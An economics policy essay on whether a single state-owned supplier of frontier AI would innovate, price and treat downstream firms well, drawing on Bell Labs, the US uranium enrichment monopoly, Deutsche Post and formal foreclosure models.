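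Chen, Igami and colleagues (2018) warn in *Privatization and Productivity in China* that patents are a poor measure of innovation in China because officials set targets for them. They looked at productivity instead and found that privatization raised it, but by less in sectors the government regarded as strategic. Frontier AI would certainly be one of those sectors.

Studies of companies on China's stock markets also disagree. Lo and Gao (2021) found that state firms tended to be more innovative than others between 2007 and 2018, while Pu and Zulkafli (2024) found that the answer depends on whether central or local government firms do most of the innovating. *Impact of mixed ownership reforms on firm innovation* (2022) comes closest to the case of a sole supplier. It reports that state firms innovated more after they took on private shareholders, particularly in monopolistic industries. The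 effect may have been stronger there because state monopolies had the most room to improve.

### What state firms got for their research money

There is stronger evidence that state firms get less from their research spending. Among the largest fifth of Chinese industrial firms in 2005–2007, state firms obtained 1.8 patents for every 10 million yuan of research spending, compared with 4.5 for private domestic firms. Some state firms may have been working on harder problems that produce fewer patents, but the gap is large.

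Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2019) found that Chinese innovation subsidies went disproportionately to state-owned firms and even more to firms with political connections. Subsidised firms obtained more patents in China but not necessarily abroad, where Chinese officials' targets have no influence.

Subsidies to listed Chinese companies rose from $4 billion in 2008 to $29 billion in 2018, according to *Do Government Subsidies Promote Productivity Growth in China?*, a brief from Stanford University's SCCEI. Whether a company got one depended more on its size than on its productivity. *Picking Winners?*, the study by Branstetter, Li and Ren behind the brief, found that even subsidies meant for research did not raise productivity growth. The study covers private companies as well as state-owned ones, so it is evidence more about how officials choose projects than about ownership. A sole state supplier's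 whole budget would depend on such choices.

Most or all of these Chinese firms had competitors, so their record is weak evidence of what happens when a country has only one source of a technology.

### Bell's inventions and everyone else's

The Bell System, which ran most of America's telephones, was a regulated monopoly. Its research arm, Bell Labs, had about 6,000 staff in 1950 and invented the transistor and an early practical solar cell. Telephone customers paid for research that might not produce anything useful for decades. Bell is the best example of a highly inventive monopoly that funded long-term research, though it was always privately owned.

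Bell also owned patents that other inventors needed. In 1956 it settled a competition lawsuit by agreeing to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge. These made up 1.3% of all US patents then in force. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) measured the effect by counting how often other companies' new patents cited Bell's, compared with similar patents that the settlement did not cover. Citations rose by 17% over the next five years. Those from start-ups and individual inventors rose by 32%, and those from large, old companies by only about 6%. Gordon Moore, a founder of Intel, said the lawsuit had allowed the independent chip industry "to really get started".

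The increase came almost entirely from outside telecommunications. Bell's local telephone companies still bought their equipment from Bell's factories and refused to connect other companies' telephones, so a rival with free use of the patents had nobody to sell to. In the journal version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) likewise report a lasting increase only in other industries.

A sole state supplier of AI could go further than Bell and publish its training methods, since it would have no shareholders who wanted them kept secret. Outsiders might then make discoveries in fields such as robotics or drug design. But they would not be allowed to use what they had learned to build frontier models, so the supplier would have to make all the improvements to those models itself, as Bell did with telephones.

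### Letting officials choose

Adam Thierer's case against government control, which R Street published in 2026, depends more on a view of how discovery works than on any one study. Thierer argues that nobody knows in advance which ideas will succeed, so many firms have to try them and most have to fail. Under state ownership, officials would decide which technical approaches to develop, and companies would put their effort into pleasing those officials. Agencies are also good at preserving what already exists. A few years ago the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI developers, and an official choosing a national supplier then would probably have overlooked them.

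As an example of political interference, Thierer cites the Trump administration's use of its special stake in U.S. Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois. Politicians could interfere in AI in similar ways, such as by keeping a data centre open because a senator wants it or continuing a line of research because a president has praised it in a speech.

Schneier and Sanders reply that American public institutions have produced major innovations in spaceflight, telecommunications and nuclear power. The internet, Thierer's favourite example, grew out of a network that the US Defense Department funded. But most of the growth that Thierer admires came after the government opened the internet to private companies. The record of public research is therefore a good argument for a well-funded public laboratory, but a weaker one for closing its competitors.

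France tried something nearer to a state monopoly. In 1982 its telephone administration launched Minitel, a national online service with free terminals, and by the 1990s millions of people used it to book trains and look up telephone numbers. It was far ahead of what most Americans had at home. Then the internet overtook it, and in 1997 Prime Minister Lionel Jospin warned that Minitel could hold back the development of new services. The French state built a good system early but was slow to replace it, which broadly fits Arrow's argument.

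Schneier and Sanders would also accept some slowdown. They want public laboratories to limit training runs according to each run's cost and public benefit, and to aim for useful products instead of AI that can do everything people can. If that succeeded, frontier models would improve more slowly by design, and many users might not mind.

### If AI does most of the research

If AI came to do most of the work of building new models, some of the arguments against a sole state supplier would weaken. Losing staff would matter less, because the state would own the AI that did most of the research. Pooling compute would also bring a larger gain, because compute would determine how many AI researchers could work at once.

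Parallel bets would be cheaper to run but perhaps less varied. A single supplier could set thousands of AI agents to work on different ideas, but if they were all copies of the same model, they would tend to overlook the same things. Five teams might in effect try only two different methods, which in the example above lowers the chance of success from 83% to 51%. Competing developers train different models, whose mistakes should overlap somewhat less.

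Slow decisions would do more damage. Suppose an experiment takes 12 weeks, plus 4 weeks for approval at a state laboratory or 1 week at a private one. The state laboratory needs 16 weeks and the private one 13, so the state laboratory takes 23% longer. If AI makes the experiment four times faster but approval takes as long as before, the totals fall to 7 weeks and 4, and the state laboratory takes 75% longer. It could keep up only by letting its managers, or the AI, approve experiments without waiting for officials, but the government would then lose some of the control it bought the laboratory to get.

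## What would a sole state supplier charge?

The OECD's quality-adjusted price index for language models fell by nearly 80% between January 2024 and April 2026. A state monopoly would remove much of the competition behind that fall, but it could charge less than a private monopoly would, because a government can choose to break even or sell at a loss.

### What buyers pay now

Buyers care less about the price of a token than about what a finished task costs. An AI agent can use far more tokens on a task than a chatbot, because it works in many steps and sends its earlier instructions, files and results back to the model at each one. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026), a study by a company that gives developers access to many models through one service, found that the average agent request in October 2026 carried 86,200 tokens. That was about 24 times as many as the average request from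 a human user. If the price per token falls by 80% while a job takes 24 times as many tokens, the job costs nearly five times as much as before:

0.2 × 24 = 4.8

Agent requests cost less per token than human ones, partly because developers store much of the repeated text and charge less for it. In one week of November, the average price on OpenRouter was 12 cents per million tokens for agents and 41 cents for human users. The average agent request still cost about seven times as much as the average human one, but it may also have done more work, so it could still have been better value for the buyer.

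Prices kept falling after April. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) reports that an index from the data company Silicon Data dropped from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to below $1 in October. A similar index from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, fell by 48% from its February peak. Both indexes measure what customers paid, so they also fall when customers move to a cheaper model, even if no developer has changed a price.

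With a sole supplier, customers would lose several of the choices that brought prices down. Customers had benefited from a price war between OpenAI and Anthropic, and some had switched to cheaper open-weight models. Ramp's chief economist, Ara Kharazian, told Phillips that a new model can move billions of dollars of business spending from one developer to another within a month. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that by September, businesses paid OpenAI 48 cents per million tokens and Anthropic 90 cents. Kharazian thought Anthropic probably had some power to charge more, but that OpenAI was reducing that power.

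However, today's prices may be too low to last. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) found that the cost of renting AI chips rose during 2026 while token prices fell. A state firm that charged more than today's developers do might only be covering its costs.

### Three prices for the same model

An example with invented numbers shows how much the government's choice of pricing rule matters. Suppose that demand for a year is

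Q = 10 − P

where P is the price in dollars of one unit (a million tokens) and Q is the number of units sold, in billions. Each unit costs $1 to run, and training costs $10 billion a year. The supplier's profit, in billions of dollars, is then

(P − 1)(10 − P) − 10

The users' gain in the table is the difference between the most they would have paid and what they did pay.

| Pricing rule | Price per unit | Units sold | Supplier's profit | Users' gain |
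|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest profit | $5.50 | 4.5 billion | $10.25 billion | $10.1 billion |
| Break even | $2.30 | 7.7 billion | None | $29.7 billion |
| Running cost only | $1.00 | 9 billion | Loss of $10 billion | $40.5 billion |

In the example, a monopolist maximizes its profit by charging $5.50. Above that price, it loses more from customers who leave than it gains from those who stay. Real customers may respond differently. In August and September 2026, the businesses that Ramp tracks used more tokens but spent about the same amount in total. If customers always spent the same total, a monopolist could raise its price and earn the same revenue while running fewer tokens. Two months of data are not enough to tell whether customers would do this.

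At a price of $1, everyone who values a unit at more than its running cost can buy it. Users gain $40.5 billion and taxpayers cover the $10 billion loss, for a net gain of $30.5 billion, slightly more than the $29.7 billion from breaking even.

But a dollar of tax usually costs society more than a dollar, because people work or invest less to avoid paying it. If each tax dollar costs society $1.30, the $10 billion subsidy costs $13 billion, leaving only $27.5 billion. Breaking even is the better rule whenever a tax dollar costs society more than about $1.08.

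The supplier could also charge a yearly fee on top of $1 per unit. With 100 million customers, a fee of $100 each would pay for training without discouraging anyone who had paid it from using the model. But a fee that a bank would hardly notice would lead some students to go without the model.

The state firm could waste a good deal before its users would prefer a private monopolist. Its running cost would have to rise from $1 to about $3.28 per unit before its break-even price reached the monopolist's $5.50. The monopolist's profit, unlike wasted money, goes to somebody. If we count that profit as a benefit, the state firm does better for society as a whole only until its running cost reaches about $2.05. The state firm would have a harder time outperforming several competing developers, at least in a market large enough to support them.

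### Why officials might choose another price

A break-even rule still leaves room for politics, because officials decide what counts as a cost. Suppose they assume that the model in the example will stay useful for two years instead of one, and spread the $10 billion over both. Ignoring interest, the price falls from $2.30 to about $1.59. If a better foreign model makes theirs obsolete after the first year, taxpayers have to cover the unrecovered $5 billion. A minister could therefore lower AI prices before an election without asking the legislature for a subsidy.

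A government short of money might prefer a high price, as many governments once did with their monopolies on salt and tobacco. In the example, raising the price from $2.30 to $5.50 would bring in $10.25 billion but cost users $19.5 billion, or about $1.91 for every dollar raised. Ordinary taxes would do less harm, since they cost $1.30 for every dollar raised. A small profit is easier to defend. If the government used that profit to reduce other taxes, the best price would be about $2.69.

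Neither a low price nor a subsidy helps if there are too few chips. Suppose the state firm has compute for only 5 billion units, but customers want 7.7 billion at $2.30. A price of $5 would reduce demand to 5 billion, but the firm would then make a $10 billion profit, which a break-even rule forbids. It would have to ration access through queues, monthly limits or official priorities instead.

If the firm gave out those units at random among people willing to pay $2.30, some units would go to users who value them at $3, while some users who value them at $9 would get none. Users would get about $6.8 billion less value from the same chips than if the price rose to $5. The firm would also lose $3.5 billion, because it would sell too few units to pay for training.

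Rationing by price could let an advertising agency outbid a public hospital. The government could give the hospital money to buy tokens and let the hospital decide whether it needed AI more than another nurse. But ministers might find it easier to reserve compute for the hospital, the army and their own departments, especially if the reservation did not appear in any budget.

The supplier could also charge different customers different prices. A university that would pay no more than $1.50 per unit would still cover the $1 running cost and contribute 50 cents towards training. A discount given to a company because it has friends in government would not have this justification. Vipra and Korinek point to American utility law, which requires companies to charge similar customers the same price for similar service, though officials would still have to decide which customers are similar.

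A sole supplier could also make people pay more without raising any price. Ramp found that in April 2026 businesses paid an average of 7 cents per million tokens for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano model and $1.42 for GPT-5.5. A monopolist could withdraw its small model and leave customers with only the expensive one.

A break-even rule gives managers little reason to save money. If the firm wastes a billion dollars, it can add the billion to the bills of its customers, who have no other supplier. A private monopolist that wastes a billion dollars loses most or all of it from its own profit.

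### America's uranium monopoly

The United States ran a monopoly of this kind in nuclear fuel. Most reactors need uranium that has been enriched to contain more of the isotope uranium-235 than natural ore does. From 1969 the federal government enriched uranium for electricity companies at three plants in Tennessee, Kentucky and Ohio. It was the only supplier in the country and, until the mid-1970s, in the non-communist world.

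Like AI, uranium enrichment needed very expensive facilities and had customers who could not work without the product. But enriched uranium does not become obsolete within months, as an AI model does, and a government agency rather than a state-owned firm ran the plants until the 1990s.

#### Congress chooses to break even

A 1964 US law required the price of uranium enrichment to give the government "reasonable compensation". The Atomic Energy Commission, the agency in charge, took this to mean recovering its costs. In 1966 it promised to charge no more than $30 per unit of enrichment work, adjusted for power and labour costs, and in 1967 it set the price at $26. The Commission had built the plants for weapons, and it charged the cost of much of their spare capacity to national defence.

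In 1969 President Nixon asked the Commission to run enrichment more like a business. The Commission proposed a price that included the profit a private company would want, which would have made the monopoly a source of revenue. Congress refused, and in 1970 it changed the law so that prices had to recover the government's costs "over a reasonable period of time", as Montange (1986) recounts in *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program and the Criteria and Full Cost Recovery*.

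The US government generally charged too little for uranium enrichment. The General Accounting Office, which audited federal agencies for Congress, compared costs and prices in *Information on DOE's Costing and Pricing of Uranium Enrichment Services* (1984). In 1971 the average unit cost $34.01 and sold for $26.71. Costs exceeded prices in nine of the thirteen years to 1983. The programme's accounts still showed a small accumulated profit because the accountants had averaged the cost of new production with that of older, cheaper stock, which lowered the recorded cost of the units sold.

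Even a price that covered all these costs would have been a subsidy, according to GAO's *Uranium Enrichment Services Pricing* (1980), because the law left out charges a private company would have to include. GAO's *Fair Value Pricing of Uranium Enrichment Services* (1981) lists taxes, insurance and a return for shareholders among these charges.

#### A shortage that customers helped to create

In the early 1970s the Commission expected nuclear power to grow so fast that its plants would run out of capacity. It could not discourage orders by charging more than its costs, so in 1973 it told customers to sign firm contracts about eight years before they needed the fuel, and set deadlines for signing. A reactor is expensive and useless without fuel, so electricity companies ordered as much as they might conceivably need. By the end of June 1974 they had asked for enough fuel to supply 257,000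 megawatts of reactors, on top of 107,000 megawatts already under contract, and the Commission stopped taking orders.

Electricity companies later cancelled many of the reactors, but they still had contracts for the fuel. Companies could behave similarly if compute were scarce. A company that feared the state supplier might turn it away next year would have good reason to reserve more compute than it needed, which would make the shortage worse.

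#### Customers find another supplier

When the Commission stopped taking new orders, foreign governments went ahead with their own enrichment plants. By 1984 the American share of the foreign market had fallen from 100% to about 35%. The US Department of Energy, which had taken over the plants, charged between $138.65 and $149.85 per unit. Foreign suppliers reportedly charged $100 to $117, and some electricity companies sold surplus fuel for as little as $90.

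The break-even rule made it harder to win customers back. Bodde (1985), an official of the Congressional Budget Office, told Congress that lost sales would spread the fixed costs over fewer units, so the price would have to rise and more customers would leave. The same could happen to the AI supplier in the example. If it lost half its demand at every price to foreign or open-weight models, its break-even price would rise from $2.30 to $5. If it lost slightly more than half, no price would cover its costs.

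The Department of Energy tried to lower its price by changing what it counted as a cost. It wanted to promise customers a price of no more than $135, but it had calculated $161.91. It removed about $10 by leaving out 60% of the depreciation on its old plants. It removed another $17 by valuing its stock of natural uranium at the $9 a pound the government had once paid, when the market price was about $40. In 1985 GAO concluded that these changes amounted to an unlawful subsidy.

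Bodde showed that accounting choices could change the price even further. The largest part of the $161.91 was $56.80 of interest on the government's investment, at a rate well above what Bodde considered normal for long-term government borrowing. If the rate were lower and the Treasury wrote off about $3 billion it had already spent, the price could fall to $75 by 1990. Economists would call this pricing at marginal cost, the equivalent of charging $1 in the AI example.

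#### Did monopoly make enrichment expensive?

The average unit cost more than five times as much in 1983 as in 1971, while consumer prices rose about two and a half times. Some of the increase came from decisions for which customers could not punish the supplier at the time. Officials had agreed to pay for electricity whether or not they used it, and they spent more than $1 billion on power they didn't use. They had also overestimated future demand for enrichment roughly tenfold. But electricity companies had ordered too many reactors as well, so state ownership was not the only cause.

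The Department of Energy's response once customers could leave is better evidence that its monopoly had weakened the pressure to cut costs. It abandoned a new plant after spending $2.7 billion on it, put one of its old plants on standby and cut the price to $125 in October 1985. An assistant secretary admitted that "we have acted as though we are monopolists when we are not".

Governments also owned the new European suppliers, Urenco and Eurodif. In 1989 GAO found that they charged their own partners $178 and $193 a unit but were willing to undercut the American price of $117 to win customers in the United States. A state supplier of AI could likewise charge more at home, where customers would have no choice, than in countries where it had to compete.

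#### Selling the monopoly

Congress transferred the business to a government-owned company, USEC, under a 1992 law, and the government sold USEC to private investors in July 1998. The Treasury received about $1.9 billion, according to GAO's *Implications of the U.S. Purchase of Russian Highly Enriched Uranium* (2000). By October 2000 USEC's shares had lost over 60% of their value and the company had decided to stop enrichment at one of its two remaining plants. The Department of Energy then announced a $630 million plan that included keeping the plant ready for a possible restart.

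USEC also bought uranium from dismantled Russian warheads on the government's behalf, under an arrangement meant to keep the material out of other hands. In 1999, when falling prices made the work less profitable, USEC considered quitting the role unless the government paid it $200 million. It stayed on without the payment but told GAO that its priority as a private company was to remain profitable.

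USEC filed for bankruptcy in March 2014 with $1.07 billion of debt, after a glut of nuclear fuel (McCarty and Milford, 2014, *Uranium Producer USEC Files for Bankruptcy Protection*). It survived under a new name, Centrus Energy. The bankruptcy is weak evidence about how the government had priced enrichment, because it came almost sixteen years after the government sold the company, and USEC had inherited old plants that used enormous amounts of electricity.

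The government had kept helping USEC because it could not easily do without the company. Under international agreements, the United States must use uranium enriched with American technology for its nuclear weapons, and USEC was the only company with that technology, according to GAO's *Enhanced Transparency Could Clarify Costs, Market Impact, Risk, and Legal Authority* (2014). In the two years before it announced its bankruptcy plans, USEC received $257 million in federal aid, according to a news summary from the Society of Environmental Journalists. A government that sold its only supplier of frontier AI could likewise end up paying to keep a private company in business.

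## What would happen to the firms that build on the model?

Firms that build on a sole supplier's model, such as makers of legal assistants and coding tools, would depend on the supplier for the model's price, speed and reliability. The supplier would also decide when they got new versions and what they could use the model for, and it might sell products that compete with theirs. No firm has had this much power over frontier models, so the evidence comes from economic theory, private developers and state-owned postal services.

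### What the supplier controls

Harvey and Thomson Reuters both sell AI assistants to lawyers, and both adapted OpenAI's models with their own legal data. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) describes how such arrangements usually work. The developer keeps the model's weights private. The firm building on the model cleans its data, uploads it to the developer's computers and pays for further training, called fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model stays on those computers, and the firm pays again whenever its customers use it. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours preparing 30,000 legal questions. If it lost access to OpenAI's service, it would keep the questions but lose the model it had trained on them.

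The supplier also learns a good deal about its customers' businesses. Even if a contract forbids it from reading their data, it can tell from the number of requests which products are growing, and it could copy the successful ones.

Some developers already compete with their customers. Anthropic sells model access to the makers of coding tools such as Cursor and Replit, and it also sells its own coding tool, Claude Code. *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson, 2026) found no public evidence by April 2026 that Claude Code got better service than competing tools. According to *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, revised November 2026), Cursor combines models from several developers. It can therefore send its work to another model if one becomes slow. If the state had the only frontier model, Cursor could switch only to a less capable one.

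Early access to a new model could matter more than speed. A better design can partly make up for a coding tool's slow answers, but not for lacking a model that its competitor has. Besanson points out that the competitor's advantage lasts as long as the supplier chooses to withhold the model.

### When it pays to harm a customer

Economists use the word foreclosure for denying or worsening rivals' access to an input they need, in order to weaken them in another market. A supplier that does this loses wholesale income, because the rival sells less and so buys less. It gains if enough of the rival's customers move to its own product. Foreclosure pays when

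D × M > W

where D is the share of the rival's lost sales that the supplier captures, M is the supplier's margin on each of those sales, and W is the wholesale margin it gives up on each sale the rival loses.

Suppose the supplier earns $6 on each sale of its own product and $2 from selling access for each sale the rival makes. Harming the rival is profitable if the supplier captures more than one-third of the sales the rival loses. If it captures half, for example, it gains $3 for every $2 it gives up. If it captures a quarter, it gains only $1.50 for the same $2.

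A sole supplier would reach that threshold more easily, because all the other downstream firms buy from it too. Suppose it slows down one rival's service and captures a quarter of the lost sales, while half go to other firms that use its model. For each sale the rival loses, the supplier gains an average of $1.50 on its own product and $1 in wholesale margin from the other firms, which together exceed the $2 it loses. If there were several suppliers, some of that half would go to firms using a different model.

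An unregulated monopolist can share in a customer's success by charging it more, which is the usual argument against worrying too much about foreclosure. A rule that held the wholesale margin to 50 cents would prevent this, and harming a rival would then be profitable if the supplier captured just one in twelve of the sales the rival lost. A price rule meant to protect downstream firms could therefore lead the supplier to give them worse service, unless the rule also limited the supplier's margin on its own products.

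### Three models of the AI market

Besanson's model covers this kind of harm in detail. One supplier sells access to several rivals and runs an application of its own. The quality of each application depends partly on the service it gets from the model and partly on its maker's own effort. The supplier chooses the access fee and the quality of service for itself and for everyone else, and it tries to earn as much profit as possible. It gives rivals worse service than its own application when

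α m S(1 − S + s) > p ρ η / q

On the left, α is how much an application's quality depends on the model's service, m is the supplier's margin on its own application, S is that application's market share and s is each rival's share. Together they measure what the supplier gains by widening the gap in quality. On the right, p is the access fee, ρ is the chance a rival enters the market, η is how strongly that chance depends on the service, and q is the quality of service the rival gets. Together they measure the fees the supplier loses when poor service keeps rivals out of the market.

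In this model, η also covers rivals that switch to another developer. A sole supplier's customers can't do that, so η would be lower and the supplier would have more reason to treat them badly. Poor service also gives a rival less reason to improve the rest of its product, because those improvements win fewer customers when the model is slow. If switching is expensive, the supplier does best to treat everyone well until they depend on it and then worsen the service.

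The direction of the effects in the model is more believable than their size. The model probably overstates the temptation, because rivals in it pay a flat fee, so the supplier loses income only when a rival stays out of the market or leaves it. Real developers charge mostly by the token and would lose some income on every sale that a rival lost. Besanson also estimates the gap in service for real companies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and puts Google's at 0.27. The paper presents these estimates as a rough ranking of risks, but they don't follow from its formula, which can't produce a gap above about 0.08 with the values listed for Google.

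Xu and colleagues ask instead whether it helps if the supplier and the downstream firm become one company. In their two-period model, one developer is the only supplier in the first period, and a competitor arrives in the second. A single downstream firm adapts the developer's model for its users and gets better at adapting that particular model with experience. The developer chooses a high or low fee and decides how much technical information to publish. Publishing more makes its own model easier to adapt but also helps the competitor's model.

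A merger between a model developer and a downstream business removes the fee between them, so the business spends more on adapting the model. But it commits the business to that developer's model, even if a competitor's would be easier to adapt. Xu and colleagues find that the merger benefits consumers when experience with one model is valuable enough, and can harm them otherwise.

The paper's equations also show what happens if a law keeps the competitor out. The table uses the numbers from one of the paper's illustrations and assumes that experience has no value. Its last two rows extend the model to cover this ban and assume that a separate supplier keeps charging the high fee.

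| Arrangement | Product quality, first period | Product quality, second period |
|---|---|---|
| Separate firms, competitor arrives | 3.1 | 14.1 |
| Merged firm, tied to its own model | 6.3 | 6.3 |
| Separate firms, competitor banned | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Merged firm, competitor banned | 6.3 | 6.3 |

Once the competitor is banned, the merger looks like a clear improvement, because the ban has already done the damage the merger would have done. But the model has only one downstream firm, so it can't show what a merger would do to the other firms that need the same supplier, which is the main worry about a state supplier with its own products.

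Qian and colleagues study a supplier that sells no products of its own, so it does not compete with the firms that build on its model. Two downstream firms buy fine-tuning and access from it and compete on price and quality. In this economic model, policies that make them compete harder on quality, such as rules against exaggerated claims about AI products, always help consumers. They also raise the supplier's profit and reduce the downstream firms' profits. Policies that make the firms compete harder on price help consumers only when computing or preparing data is expensive. Firms that have to cut their prices earn less from each improvement, so they spend less on fine-tuning and their products get worse. Subsidies for computing help consumers only when the costs of computing and preparing data are low.

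As computing gets cheaper in this model, consumers and the supplier gain, but the downstream firms' profits can fall. A supplier could therefore take much of the benefit of better technology even if it never competed with its customers.

All three models assume a supplier that seeks profit, but some of their results do not depend on that.

| Model | Holds whoever owns the supplier | Depends on a profit-seeking supplier |
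|---|---|---|
| Besanson | Downstream firms try less hard when their service is poor | The supplier worsens rivals' service when its own margin is high |
| Xu and colleagues | Users lose if a firm cannot switch to a model that is easier to adapt | The supplier cuts its fee or publishes less to keep the downstream firm as a customer |
| Qian and colleagues | At given access prices, competition on price reduces spending on quality | The access prices themselves, and so which policies help consumers |

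### A state firm that wants to grow

A state-owned supplier might seem less dangerous to its customers, since it has less reason to chase profit at their expense. Sappington and Sidak (2003), in *Incentives for Anticompetitive Behavior by Public Enterprises*, argue that the opposite is often true. Managers of state firms don't have to fear a takeover, and people tend to judge them by the size of what they run. Suppose such a firm cares about revenue, R, as well as profit, which is revenue minus cost, C. If w is the weight it gives to revenue, it maximizes

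wR + (1 − w)(R − C) = R − (1 − w)C

The firm therefore behaves as if someone else were paying part of its costs, or half of them if it gives revenue and profit equal weight.

This can lead it to sell below cost. If a product costs $10 to supply and a 1% price cut raises sales by 3%, a private firm would charge $15. A state firm that counted only half its costs would charge $7.50, and it could keep doing so for years because it does not plan to bankrupt its rivals and then raise the price.

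The same reasoning applies to raising a rival's costs. When the rival has to charge more, some of its customers move to the state firm, which values the extra revenue and partly ignores the cost of serving them. In Sappington and Sidak's model, the less the state firm cares about profit, the more it raises its rival's costs.

But their model leaves out the wholesale income that a supplier gives up when it harms a customer, and this weakens the result. Suppose the state firm's own product sells for $20 and costs $14, while access sells for $3 and costs $1. The margins are $6 and $2, as before, so a private firm that captured a quarter of the lost sales would lose money by harming its rival. A state firm that counts only half its costs values a sale of its own product at $13 and a wholesale sale at $2.50. A quarter of $13 is $3.25, so it would gain by harming the rival. If its own product sold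 for $10 and cost $4, however, a quarter of the lost sales would be worth only $2, less than the $2.50 it would give up, and it would leave the rival alone. The danger is greatest for products that cost a lot to supply, such as a service with a large support staff.

There is some evidence that state firms behave like this. Germany's Deutsche Post had a legal monopoly on letters and competed with private companies for parcels. In 2001 the European Commission found that for five years Deutsche Post's prices for mail-order parcels had not covered the extra cost of carrying them, while its letters earned more than enough to make up the difference. Sappington and Sidak (2003) discuss the case in *Competition Law for State-Owned Enterprises* and mention that they had worked as consultants for UPS, whose complaint led to the case.

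Private firms also shift costs. Geddes (2004) notes that defence contractors move costs from products that face competition to contracts for which they are the only supplier. But fines, the usual punishment, may be less effective against state-owned firms. Sappington and Sidak point out that a fine may not deter a firm that cares little about profit or can pass the bill to taxpayers.

The argument for a public owner is that it can tell the firm to pursue a better goal than size. A firm that tried to maximize the benefit to the whole country would count its rivals' profits and their customers' gains along with its own, and would have no reason to ruin a rival's good legal assistant to promote a worse one of its own. Sappington and Sidak accept that such a firm would not generally sell below cost. They set this case aside mainly because it assumes that managers do what the owner wants.

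Deutsche Post had a public mandate too. It had to keep an office in every town of more than 2,000 people and deliver most ordinary parcels within two working days. But these duties were to the public and gave managers no reason to care about UPS. An AI supplier's mandate would have to be more specific, and managers' pay would have to depend on meeting it. Managers would see other chatbots as a nuisance if ministers judged them by how many people used the state's own. If ministers instead looked at how much business other firms did with the model, managers who wanted to grow would have good reason to help those firms. A supplier with no products of its own would have that reason whatever its mandate, which is one argument for separating training models from selling products.

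### Other reasons to favour or refuse a customer

Governments also have aims other than profit and size. Sappington and Sidak leave national security and redistribution out of their model, and both could affect who gets access to a state's AI. A government might give a defence contractor the newest model a year before anyone else, refuse a foreign drug company to help a domestic one, or reserve capacity for a company that promises to build a factory in a poor region. Some of these choices might be good for the country, but downstream firms would find them hard to predict, and investors would hesitate to fund a product that a new minister could end.

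Usage rules would give officials more influence. Every large developer forbids some uses of its models, but today a customer who finds one company's rules too strict can try another's. A sole supplier's rules would work much like laws for the whole industry. A ban on giving medical advice, for example, could shut down every start-up that offers it, including ones that doctors find useful.

Confidential data would be a bigger problem than it is with a private supplier. A law firm suing the government might not want to prepare its case on the government's model, even if the contract promised confidentiality. Tax advisers and newspapers would have similar worries. Some would use a weaker model on their own computers, and the companies that sell them AI tools built on the government's model would lose customers.

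Safety can be a legitimate reason to withhold a model, but a supplier can also use it as an excuse. Besanson suggests three conditions for telling the difference. The supplier should publish its reasons in advance, give access to everyone with a comparable need for the model, including competitors, and state what has to happen before it releases the model more widely. A state supplier could meet the same conditions, though it might want to keep its reasons secret on security grounds.

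### Competitive neutrality

Many governments have accepted competitive neutrality, the principle that a state firm should get no advantage over its competitors because of who owns it, which is meant to prevent this kind of favouritism. The OECD adopted a recommendation on it in 2021, and its *Competitive Neutrality Toolkit* offers practical advice on competition law, regulation, public purchasing, state support and public service duties. Under the recommendation, governments should also ensure that firms do not regulate the markets in which they compete (Council of the EU, 2025).

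The US Postal Service shows why that last rule is needed. It can stop other carriers from using mailboxes that customers own. It also once refused to deliver letters to mailboxes rented from private shops unless the address included "PMB", which showed senders that the address was not a real office. An AI supplier that approved other firms' products as safe would have similar power over its competitors.

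Ordinary competition law may not apply to a state firm. In 2004 the US Supreme Court held that federal antitrust law did not apply to the Postal Service. Congress had to pass a law in 2006 to apply it to postal services that face competition. Foreign companies sometimes have another legal option, because trade agreements such as the one between the United States, Mexico and Canada contain chapters on state-owned firms, according to *Interplay of Competition Law and Free Trade Agreements in Regulating State-Owned Enterprises* (2023). UPS brought a claim over Canada Post under an earlier agreement in 2000 and lost in 2007.

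A law that makes one firm the only supplier of frontier models breaks the principle of competitive neutrality in that market. Governments could still apply the principle downstream, where the state's chatbot would compete with private ones, but they would have trouble working out what equal treatment means. Robins (2022), in *Competitive Neutrality and the Role of the State in The Market*, suggests borrowing from the EU's state aid rules, under which officials often ask whether a private investor would have provided the money on the same terms. If the country has no private frontier developer, officials have no similar domestic investment to use as a comparison. They could look at the old accounts of the companies the state had replaced, but AI prices and costs change so fast that these would soon be out of date.

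Shared costs make the problem worse. Suppose the state firm spends $10 billion on training and supplies 10 billion units, half to its own chatbot and half to other firms. Each unit costs $1 to run. If the chatbot and the other firms share the training cost equally, each unit costs $2 for everyone. But the state firm could argue that it has a public duty to train the model anyway, so other firms should pay for all the training. They would then pay $3 per unit, while the chatbot's units would cost $1.

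The European Commission accepted a similar argument in the Deutsche Post case. Because the company had to keep a parcel network for the public, the Commission did not count the cost of maintaining that network against its mail-order parcels. It counted only the costs that would disappear if the mail-order business stopped, including half the cost of local transport. Sappington and Sidak could find no obvious basis for that share, and they think state firms should have to charge more than just enough to cover those costs.

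The Commission also ordered Deutsche Post to move its parcel business into a separate company and to supply competitors on the same terms as that company. An AI supplier could likewise charge its own chatbot division the same $3 per unit that it charged competitors. But if the chatbot division lost money at that price, the model division would gain the same amount, and the government that owned both would be no worse off. A private competitor that lost money at $3 would have to close. A regulator could address this by checking that the chatbot's price covered the $3 and all its other costs. The regulator could get a good idea of what those other costs should be from private chatbot makers, but could not use them to judge whether $3 was a fair price for the model.

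Equal service is easier to check than a fair price. Besanson proposes sending identical requests through a developer's own application and through the access it sells to others, at the same time of day and over several months, then comparing speed, errors and the amount of text each accepts. This needs no private benchmark because both services come from the same supplier. The results can be hard to interpret because the developer's application often has its own search tools and stored instructions. If the state firm gave everyone the same slow service, the test would not detect it, and downstream firms would notice only if they could compare it with a foreign supplier's.

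## Would one state supplier be more secure?

Security may be a government's best reason for accepting a supplier that costs more or improves more slowly. But a single supplier could make a country safer in some ways and less safe in others. A government may want to stop thieves from copying the weights, keep the service running, prevent accidents with powerful models, and avoid a dangerous race with other countries. The evidence comes from security research, recent incidents at private developers and older government programmes.

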